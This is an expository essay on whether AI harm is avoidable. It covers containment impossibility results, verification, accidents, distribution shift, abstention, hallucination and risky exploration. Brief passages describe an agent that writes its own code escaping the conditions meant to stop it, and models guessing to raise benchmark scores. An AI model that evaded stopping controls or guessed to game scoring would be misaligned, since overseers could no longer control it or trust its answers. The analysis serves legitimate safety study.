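The computation view rests on a theorem and does not depend on data. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always correctly determine whether a given program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Suppose a program Halt(P, x) could do this for any program P running on any input x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes any program P, uses Halt to check whether P would halt on its own code, and does the opposite. D runs forever if P would halt, and halts if P would run forever. When D is run on its own code, it therefore halts if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

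The same reasoning applies to harm. Take "harm" to mean sending some forbidden command, such as one that opens a valve and floods a building. Suppose Harm(R) could determine, for every program R, whether R ever sends the command. Given any program T and input I, we could write a new program R that does two things:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can affect nothing outside.
2. If T finishes, it sends the forbidden command.

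R does harm if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets past the first step. We could therefore use Harm(R) to determine whether T halts on I, for any T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist. Computer scientists call this a reduction, because it turns any instance of the halting problem into an instance of the harm problem.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to all non-trivial semantic properties of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For any such property, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof replaces the forbidden command in step 2 with any program that has the property. (If a program that never produces anything also has the property, the proof uses the opposite property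 instead.) The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which a checker can establish by counting.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this to a machine far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a perfect containment system with two parts. One determines whether running program R on input D would harm humans, and the other blocks R if it would. Their proof that the first part cannot exist is essentially the reduction above. They assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has some way of harming people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every instance.

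The theorem leaves many questions open, some of which Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. People run billions of programs without proof that, for example, launching a phone app won't start a nuclear war, but for practical purposes they are confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, a checker for harmful machines would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. These errors need not let harmful programs through, however. A checker that rejects every program never approves a harmful one, though it is useless. A better checker could approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, which is a form of abstention.

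*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) builds on Alfonseca and colleagues' construction and extends the analysis from a program's outputs to its observable behaviour. Harmful programs are easier to identify than safe ones. If a program sends the forbidden command on some input, a tester who runs it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually see it do so, but this testing can never confirm that a program is safe. A set of rules can therefore certify many safe programs without error, perhaps infinitely many, but it will always miss some.

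For every checker, there is some program it fails on, but this does not imply that there is a program on which every checker fails. For any particular program, either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "harmful" is right, though it is hard to know which. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, says that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

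*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws the stronger conclusion, from Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's related work on the limits of proof, that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system that is unpredictable in one respect can be entirely predictable in another. For example, programmers can make sure that a strong chess program makes only legal moves, even though nobody can predict which ones it will choose.

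### Proofs about particular programs

Engineers can choose to build a program whose properties they know how to prove, so they do not have to be able to certify every program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and argue that developers should build safety into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. If developers start with components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, the resulting system has the property too. They can build infinitely many systems this way without having to decide whether an arbitrary system has the property.

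An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs, but this is rarely practical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10^236 possible images. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter that uses a function J(i, o) to determine whether output o is acceptable for input i. The system releases acceptable outputs and replaces the rest with a harmless default. It provably never releases an output that J rejects, even if nobody understands the network inside.

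The guarantee weakens when developers make an agent by running the network in a loop. Each output then leads to another step, and the system may never finish, so there may be no final output for J to evaluate. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Another option is to subtract a growing penalty for time from the system's reward, so that beyond some point it always scores better by stopping. They connect the problem to the degree of autonomy, since an agent that writes and runs its own code can more easily escape the conditions meant to stop it. The computation view supports the design view here, because developers choose whether to build the loop that creates the mathematical obstacle.

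If a system always halts, its safety is decidable in principle, but it may still be unsafe. Melo and colleagues note that the same methods could produce a provably misaligned machine. Safety also often doesn't require halting. If harm means releasing a forbidden output, a program that runs forever and releases nothing does no harm, so filtering every output would be enough. But a filter that checks outputs one at a time can approve each step of a harmful plan. For example, an agent might copy a file, rename it and delete the original, and a filter that checked only the deletion might approve it as routine.

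Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem remains even if machines are finite. He accepts that someone could verify one fixed machine at one moment, though perhaps only in principle because the task could be impractical. But a general AI, as he defines it, can rewrite itself without limit, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover every finite machine it might become. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after its next modification. In his view, a second AI could not reliably supervise the first, because any supervisor capable of the job would itself need a supervisor.

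Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that no longer change what they compute, which he calls narrow, can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that a system can rewrite itself without limit. Developers could instead allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety, which a simple program could check. The system would miss some safe improvements because it had no proof for them, but it would keep its guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, called proof-carrying code, and fairly describes it as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. Whether such a system still counts as general depends on how the term is defined, but a developer could reasonably accept the sacrifice either way.

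How far proofs about particular machines can reach is partly an empirical question. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, very simple Turing machines that run for as long as possible before halting. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the matter with a computer-checked proof that enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and decided whether each one halts. The longest run before halting is 47,176,870 steps. So a question with no general solution can be solved in a particular case that experts had left open. But the proof for machines with five states and two symbols took a large online collaboration, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view that the difficulty rises steeply with size.

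Some useful software is small enough to verify. A microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls what memory and hardware other programs may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues, working mainly at the Australian research centre NICTA, reported a computer-checked proof that seL4, a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does exactly what its formal specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods.

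The proof assumed, as its creators stated, that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine code) and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. A deeper limit is that a proof can show that a program matches a formal specification of what it should do, but not that the specification is what people need. Experts can write down the requirements for a microkernel, such as that a program without permission to read a block of memory must not be able to read it, but nobody has a comparable specification of "do not harm people".

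A verified kernel could still help by keeping an AI agent away from files it has no permission to open, whatever the agent had learned and however cleverly it planned. But it could not stop an agent with permission to send e-mail from sending a cruel or fraudulent message, because the guarantee covers only what people manage to write down. The example of the robot and the vase shows the same difficulty. Melo and colleagues also face it with their function J, and they concede that defining J is the main obstacle in practice.

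### Ariane 5 flight 501

Software that doesn't learn can also fail in new conditions, as it did on the first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the equipment that measured the rocket's position and motion failed. The rocket swerved, broke apart and exploded.

The rocket carried two identical measuring units, and engineers had reused their software from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. One routine aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. On Ariane 4, this had let crews resume a countdown quickly after a late interruption, but on Ariane 5 the routine served no purpose after lift-off. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained horizontal speed quickly enough to exceed that limit,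 but Ariane 5 did. The software detected an error and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The backup unit had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the engineers had considered this kind of overflow. They had protected four of the seven vulnerable variables but not the other three, partly to save computing capacity, because they believed those values could not grow too large. They were right for Ariane 4, but the requirements for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody had tested the units against a simulation of it.

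The accident is evidence against any version of the learning view that says only learned systems fail when conditions change. It also fits poorly with a design view that blames the pursuit of objectives, since the faulty routine only converted a number. The main computer did steer the rocket towards a planned path, but it followed fixed rules and made no open-ended search for ways to reach a goal. The incomplete-model argument fits better, because the engineers' assumptions about how fast a rocket could go did not cover the rocket they were about to launch. Autonomy mattered too, because no person could have stepped in within a fraction of a second.

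Verification might or might not have helped. A proof that the code was correct at Ariane 4's speeds would have been valid without showing that Ariane 5 flew differently. But the proof would have had to state the range of speeds it assumed, and an engineer who read it might have compared that range with Ariane 5's trajectory. The accident was avoidable, since a single realistic simulation could have revealed the fault.

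### Normal accidents and designed control

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, however careful people are, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He developed the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) from a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine into a large one. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one makes the system more complex.

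Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work on system safety Dobbe draws on, rejects this pessimism. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats safety as a problem of control. People set limits on what a system may do and enforce them through software, operators, managers and regulators. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a limit or when nobody set one. She and her colleagues had earlier criticised Perrow for concentrating on redundancy (adding spare parts), when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or slow a process down so that people can intervene.

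Both accounts fit Ariane 5 in part. As Perrow would expect, the spare unit gave no protection because it ran the same software, and events moved too fast for anyone to respond. But each unit behaved as its designers had specified, even in shutting itself down, so the accident did not begin with a broken part. From Leveson's standpoint, the project lacked a control to stop engineers from reusing the software until they had checked it against the new flight path.

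Inevitability in Perrow's sense is also conditional. He recommended that societies abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their accidents could be catastrophic and no organisation could reliably prevent them. On his account, accidents are inevitable once people build such a system, but people can choose not to build it. A defender of the design view could accept that. Perrow and Leveson differ over whether engineers can identify the necessary controls in time. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find both a control that would have prevented it, which seems to support Leveson, and an interaction that nobody foresaw, which seems to support Perrow. To test either account, someone would have to classify systems, or list their missing controls, before the accidents happen.

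Learned components make Leveson's task harder, because engineers cannot predict everything a network will do from its design, so they may not know which limits to set. They can still loosen the coupling. If a bank holds an AI agent's payments for an hour, a customer has time to cancel a bad one, whatever the model has learned. But the customer has to read the list of payments and wait an hour for the good ones.

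## Distributional shift: can a learner avoid harm in conditions it has not seen?

A spam filter trained on an employee's work mailbox will probably do badly on her private one, because the senders, content and attachments are different. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, use this example to introduce the mathematical study of what a learner's performance in one setting, the source, can guarantee about its performance in another, the target. The task is the same in both settings, but the learner has many labelled examples from the source and few or none from the target.

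Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives three reasons why a predictor with almost no error in training may fail on new cases. The cases may lie outside what the training covered, their correct answers may follow a different rule, or the predictor may have relied on a shortcut that worked only in training.

### What the guarantees depend on

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known guarantee in papers published between 2007 and 2010. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the learner collects more unlabelled examples, it holds for every rule h that the learner could adopt:

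target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong in the setting that supplied the training data. The second term, ½d, measures how much the two domains differ for a learner of this kind. Any two rules the learner could adopt may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate. A developer can estimate it without labels from the target by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The third term, λ, is the smallest total of source and target error that any single rule available to the learner can achieve. Estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled target cases, which the learner lacks.

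If the source error is 2%, ½d is 5% and λ is 1%, then h will be wrong on at most 8% of target cases. If the two domains barely overlap, ½d can approach 100% and the guarantee becomes useless, although h might still do well on the target domain.

Many researchers hoped to replace one of these terms with an assumption called covariate shift, under which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that even under covariate shift, a small λ or a small d alone guarantees nothing. In either case, there are problems on which any learner has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the target cases wrong, however many labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases it has.

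One of their examples uses points along a line. The source cases sit at the odd positions and are all labelled "no", while the target cases sit at the even positions and are all labelled "yes". The learner can only choose a cut-off, labelling everything below it "yes" and everything above it "no". The two sets alternate so evenly that d is tiny. A cut-off at the bottom gets every source case right and a cut-off at the top gets every target case right, but no cut-off does both. A learner that fits its training data perfectly will therefore mislabel nearly every case in use.

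More data from the source may not help, even when the problem looks easy. Ben-David and Ruth Urner studied a learner that knows all the target cases have the same label and only has to find out which. A single labelled target case would reveal the answer. Without one, the number of examples the learner needs grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, even if d is zero. If there are a trillion possible inputs, and the error and the chance of failure may each be at most 5%, their formula gives a minimum of about 894,000 examples.

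*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) proved a related result about representations, the internal summaries from which a network makes its predictions. If a learner chooses its representation using the source alone, that representation may beat one that treats all inputs as identical on some targets outside the source's coverage. But for every such target, there are many on which it does worse. The paper suggests this may explain why methods designed to generalise to new domains have rarely beaten ordinary training on standard tests.

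Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result counts possible targets without weighting them by likelihood. A hospital with a slightly different scanner and a world in which every diagnosis is reversed each count as one target. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, start by observing that many models seem to work easily on data quite unlike their training data. They assume that the cases can be described in some way that places target cases close to source cases with the same label. The learner must find that description, and the amount of data it needs to do so depends on the problem.

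Suppose a program that reads X-rays could rely on the shape of the lungs or on a mark that each hospital prints in the corner. If the mark does not predict illness in the training scans, the program can learn to ignore it from those scans alone. If the mark and the lungs predict illness equally well in training, but a new hospital prints marks unlike any of the old ones, unlabelled scans from that hospital are enough to show that the mark is no use. But if the new hospital prints the same marks with the opposite meaning, only labelled scans from that hospital will reveal the change, though a few may be enough. The impossibility theorems show how a program can fail without the data it needs, but such failures are not inevitable, because a developer can often choose to collect that data.

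### Declining to answer

The simplest impossibility result can be shown with arithmetic. Suppose that 90% of the cases a program meets in use resemble its training data and 10% do not. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, in which the correct yes-or-no answers are the same for familiar cases but opposite for unfamiliar ones. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the program will behave the same way in both. If it has to answer, each of its answers on an unfamiliar case is wrong in exactly one world. Its error rates on unfamiliar cases in the two worlds therefore add up to 10% of all cases, so in at least one world it errs on 5% or more. Guessing at random on the unfamiliar cases would produce errors on an average of 5% of all cases in each world.

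If the program abstains on the unfamiliar 10%, it makes none of these errors in either world, but someone else has to handle one case in ten. Suppose each error causes a loss of c and each referral a loss of r. Abstaining then results in a loss of 0.1r, while answering results in a loss of at least 0.05c in the worse world, so abstaining has the smaller worst-case loss whenever r is less than half of c. This is easily true when a doctor takes a second look at a scan that might show a tumour, but less obviously true for a film recommendation.

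The example takes for granted that the program can tell which cases are unfamiliar. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed how a learner could find out, even if an adversary who can inspect the trained classifier picks the new cases. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new cases. It then proceeds in three steps:

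1. Train an ordinary classifier h.
2. Search for a rival rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases.
3. Reject every case on which the two disagree and search again, stopping when no rival disagrees with h on more than a small share of the batch.

The method works because the true rule also agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong about many of the remaining cases, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would not have stopped.

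The guarantee depends on n, the number of training examples and also of new cases, and on v, a standard measure of how flexible the learner's class of rules is (its VC dimension). With probability at least 1 − δ, the program misclassifies at most 2ε of the new cases and rejects at most ε of cases like those in training, where

ε = √(8v ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

A rule that calls every dose within some range safe has v = 2. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.5%, so the program errs on at most 3.1% of new cases. This is a lot of data for a simple rule. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that errors and rejections together cannot, in general, shrink faster than √(v/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much when there is no shift.

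Any cap on the share of new cases the program rejects must depend on how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The cap is ε plus the distance between the two distributions. In the two-world example that distance is 10%, so the program would reject at most about 11.5% of the new cases. If the new conditions have nothing in common with the old, the program may reject every case, which would avoid mistakes but make it useless.

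The method also needs the new cases in a batch. An adversary who finds one image that h misclassifies can submit that image thousands of times, and no check on single images will catch this. Goldwasser and colleagues also give an example with no adversary. A program trained on lung scans from before 2019 might not flag any single scan of a COVID-19 patient, but a cluster of similar scans would be suspicious. They suggest that finding such a cluster afterwards could still be valuable. That is true for a new disease, but it would be too late for a car that has to brake immediately.

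Two other assumptions are strong: the correct label for each input must stay the same, and some rule in the learner's class must be exactly right. If even the best rule is wrong on a share η of cases, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, or around 10% when η = 1%. A small experiment tested a version of the algorithm whose classifier had been trained only on lower-case handwritten letters. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals, and it was accurate on those it accepted. Rejections can also fall unfairly on some groups. When a training set contains few dark-skinned faces, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more of them, or not using machine learning at all, rather than using a program that keeps rejecting dark-skinned people.

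Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, which would take impractically long for many classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), by Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan, proposes accepting or refusing a whole batch of new cases instead of single ones. The learner tests the training data and the unlabelled new cases. If they pass, it must produce a classifier with low error on the new cases, and if they fail, there is no guarantee. The test must pass when the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, so the learner cannot refuse everything, but it may refuse a harmless shift. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several classes, including rules that separate cases with a flat boundary, provided that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve. Both theories deal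 with rules far simpler than a large neural network.

### Hallucination

Language models' hallucinations, or falsehoods stated as facts, have led to a similar dispute about systems that only give advice. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, considers facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be one the text never mentioned. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about that much probability to facts it has not seen, and nothing in its training distinguishes the true ones from the far more numerous false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the model can be expected to make up birthdays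 about a fifth of the time.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, makes a broader claim using an argument like Turing's. Given any list of computable language models, a mathematician can define the correct answers so that every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. The argument belongs to the computation view and has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask. It also counts every output except the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

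In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and Vempala, now writing with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, still held that learning to imitate text produces errors, but denied that a finished system has to hallucinate. A program never hallucinates if it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". The four researchers said hallucination persists partly because of how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

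One proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

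OpenAI illustrated the effect in September 2025 with two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that people chose because GPT-4 got them wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| **GPT-5-thinking-mini** | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would put o4-mini ahead. If it also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and the newer model −4. The newer model, which abstained more often, was two percentage points less accurate but made about two-thirds fewer errors. It was still wrong on 54% of the questions it chose to answer, so it often answered when it should have abstained. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, and the questions are harder than most that users ask.

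Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adopted a similar scoring rule in its AA-Omniscience benchmark of November 2025. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Only three models in the first round scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Companies could have trained earlier models to abstain more, which favours the design view, but these scores suggest that training models to abstain well was still difficult.

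### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

When a system that only gives advice abstains, the person still has the problem but is no worse off than before. A self-driving car at speed cannot safely abstain, because it has to keep steering. When a system acts, its early mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, as with the agent that opened the wrong file.

The clearest analysis concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns to choose the action that an expert would choose in each situation. Suppose it has a probability ε of choosing wrongly at each step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into, and that a task has T steps. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never goes, such as the edge of the road, where its training gives no guidance. In the worst case it is wrong at that step and every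 step after it, which makes T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could occur gives

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The expected number of wrong steps therefore grows with the square of the task's length. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind, T²ε, in 2010.

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the sum comes to about 5 wrong steps. Roughly 90% of attempts contain no mistakes, but the rest go wrong about halfway through on average and never recover. If an expert put the program back on course after each mistake, the expected number of wrong steps would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the length to 200 steps would double the corrected program's expected mistakes to 0.2, but would roughly quadruple the uncorrected program's to about 20.

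The same program is wrong on 0.1% of steps when an expert corrects it and on about 5% when it works alone. The view that design choices cause safety problems requires this difference in error rate. But the weakness still comes partly from learning, since the program cannot recover by itself.

These figures describe the worst case. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, a program can learn from recorded demonstrations alone without the quadratic growth. Many mistakes are also harmless because they leave the program in a familiar situation, as when a car drifts a few centimetres.

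In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's driving. It then drives while the expert records what they would have done in each situation it gets into. The developers add these records to the training data, retrain the program and repeat the process. The program's error rate is now measured in the situations it gets into itself, and the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the rate is 0.001, the program makes an expected 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. In a racing game, a program that had learned only from an expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the expert rarely needed to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

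The growth is linear only if the program can learn the expert's corrections to the same accuracy, which is harder when it has to cover more situations. A single mistake must also do only limited damage once the expert takes over. If the kart can fall off a cliff, one mistake may ruin the rest of the race, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also requires an unreliable program to drive while it learns, which is fine in a game but not on a public road.

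Training can cause distributional shift even in a system that never acts on the physical world. Zhao describes how a language model starts to produce answers unlike those the raters compared as developers optimise it against human preferences. The preference data then provide little evidence about whether the new answers are good.

### Driverless cars in restricted conditions

Operators of driverless taxis deal with distributional shift largely by avoiding it. They specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself, and add new cities or types of road only after testing.

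The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show similar reductions. Waymo chose the methods and supplied the mileage, though a journal reviewed the first study and operators must report crashes to federal regulators.

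If these figures are roughly right, a system that relies heavily on learning can act in a complicated environment and do less harm than people do. That would be strong evidence against the view that learning makes serious harm unavoidable in practice. But the figures measure a whole service, including its maps, remote staff and restrictions on where it operates, so we cannot infer from them how the same software would drive on an icy road in a city it had never mapped.

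The 127 million miles are also too few to support strong conclusions about deaths yet. American drivers are involved in a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only one or two over that distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. If the software changes along the way, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

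Limiting self-driving cars to approved roads does not limit everything they encounter there. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses. Stopped school buses are common on the streets Waymo had approved, but the cars did not treat them as a reason to abstain.

Even when a car detects a problem, its cautious response can cause harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, which was meant to be the cautious response, and dragged her about 20 feet.

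Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for guidance, which works as long as few cars ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked a person to confirm first. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so fast that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service. Each request may have been reasonable, but the power cut made conditions unfamiliar for much of the fleet at the same time.

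## Exploration: must an agent risk irreversible harm in order to learn?

A self-driving car gets into unfamiliar situations because the world around it changes. A system that learns by trial and error also has to seek them out, since it learns what an action does by taking it. This is harmless if the system can recover from every mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example where it can't. An agent can take action a or action b. One earns a point each time, and the other puts the agent in a trap where it can never earn another point. The agent doesn't know which is which.

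Suppose the agent chooses *a* as its first action with probability *p*, and *b* otherwise. It falls into the trap at once with probability *p* if *a* is the bad action, and with probability 1 − *p* if *b* is. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases its chance of immediate ruin is 50% or more. In that case, over 1,000 rounds it will earn, on average, at least 500 points less than someone who knew the right action. Theorists call this shortfall regret, and usually say an agent has learned its environment if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. That can't happen here, because an agent in the trap loses a point in every later round.

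### Why theorists assume that mistakes can be undone

Most proofs that an algorithm will learn depend on assumptions that exclude this example. A common one is ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. An algorithm can then explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited, since it can always come back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

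Other proofs assume that time is divided into episodes and that the agent returns to the start after each one, as when a player restarts a video game. A fatal mistake then affects only the rest of that episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees, if designed for a wide range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This doesn't matter in a game, but it would in surgery or spacecraft control.

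A theorist can also allow traps but judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap then counts as a success, because nothing it could do would earn more reward.

### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even the forgiving standard of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the reward it can expect from its current position eventually approaches the most that any policy could get from there. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard sets no deadline and doesn't count past errors against the agent.

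Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent with no access to anything dangerous could do very little.

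The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to almost maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps coming across a red button, presses it exactly five times and then never again. A second world is identical except that a sixth press brings maximal reward forever. This world is computable too, so the agent must also become optimal there. But since the agent never presses the button a sixth time, it sees the same things in both worlds and so behaves the same way. In the second world it passes up maximal reward every time it comes across the button, so it never becomes optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning applies to any number of presses, so the agent must keep pressing the button forever.

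The argument applies to any computable sequence of actions in any situation that keeps recurring. If one such sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 1%, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about one in 23,000.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing out and could never safely check. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

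### Which agents the theorem leaves out

Cohen and colleagues name three agents, including one of their own earlier designs, that theorists had already proved asymptotically optimal in at least a weak sense. All three end up destroyed or incapacitated. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed earlier, does not necessarily end up this way. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, so it can decide that an experiment is not worth the risk.

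In a simplified version, action 0 always earns half a point. Action 1 has a 50% chance of never earning anything. Otherwise, it earns nothing until some unknown time and a full point from then on. Trying action 1 once early on is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever earn anything falls to 1/103. Another try would then lower the expected score to about 0.455 at most, so the agent stops trying it. Because the agent may be missing a better reward, it is not asymptotically optimal.

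The theorem also puts no limit on when an event will happen, so an event that is certain to happen eventually may still be very unlikely within the ten years that a cleaning robot lasts. Developers can make some events inaccessible from the start. If a robot has no connection to the valve that would flood the building, it can still mop but cannot open the valve, and the theorem still holds.

Cohen and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist as AI improves, because an advanced agent in the real world cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. AIXI doesn't rule any out either, but it gives strange environments a low probability and acts accordingly, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing them.

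### Leaving exploration to a mentor

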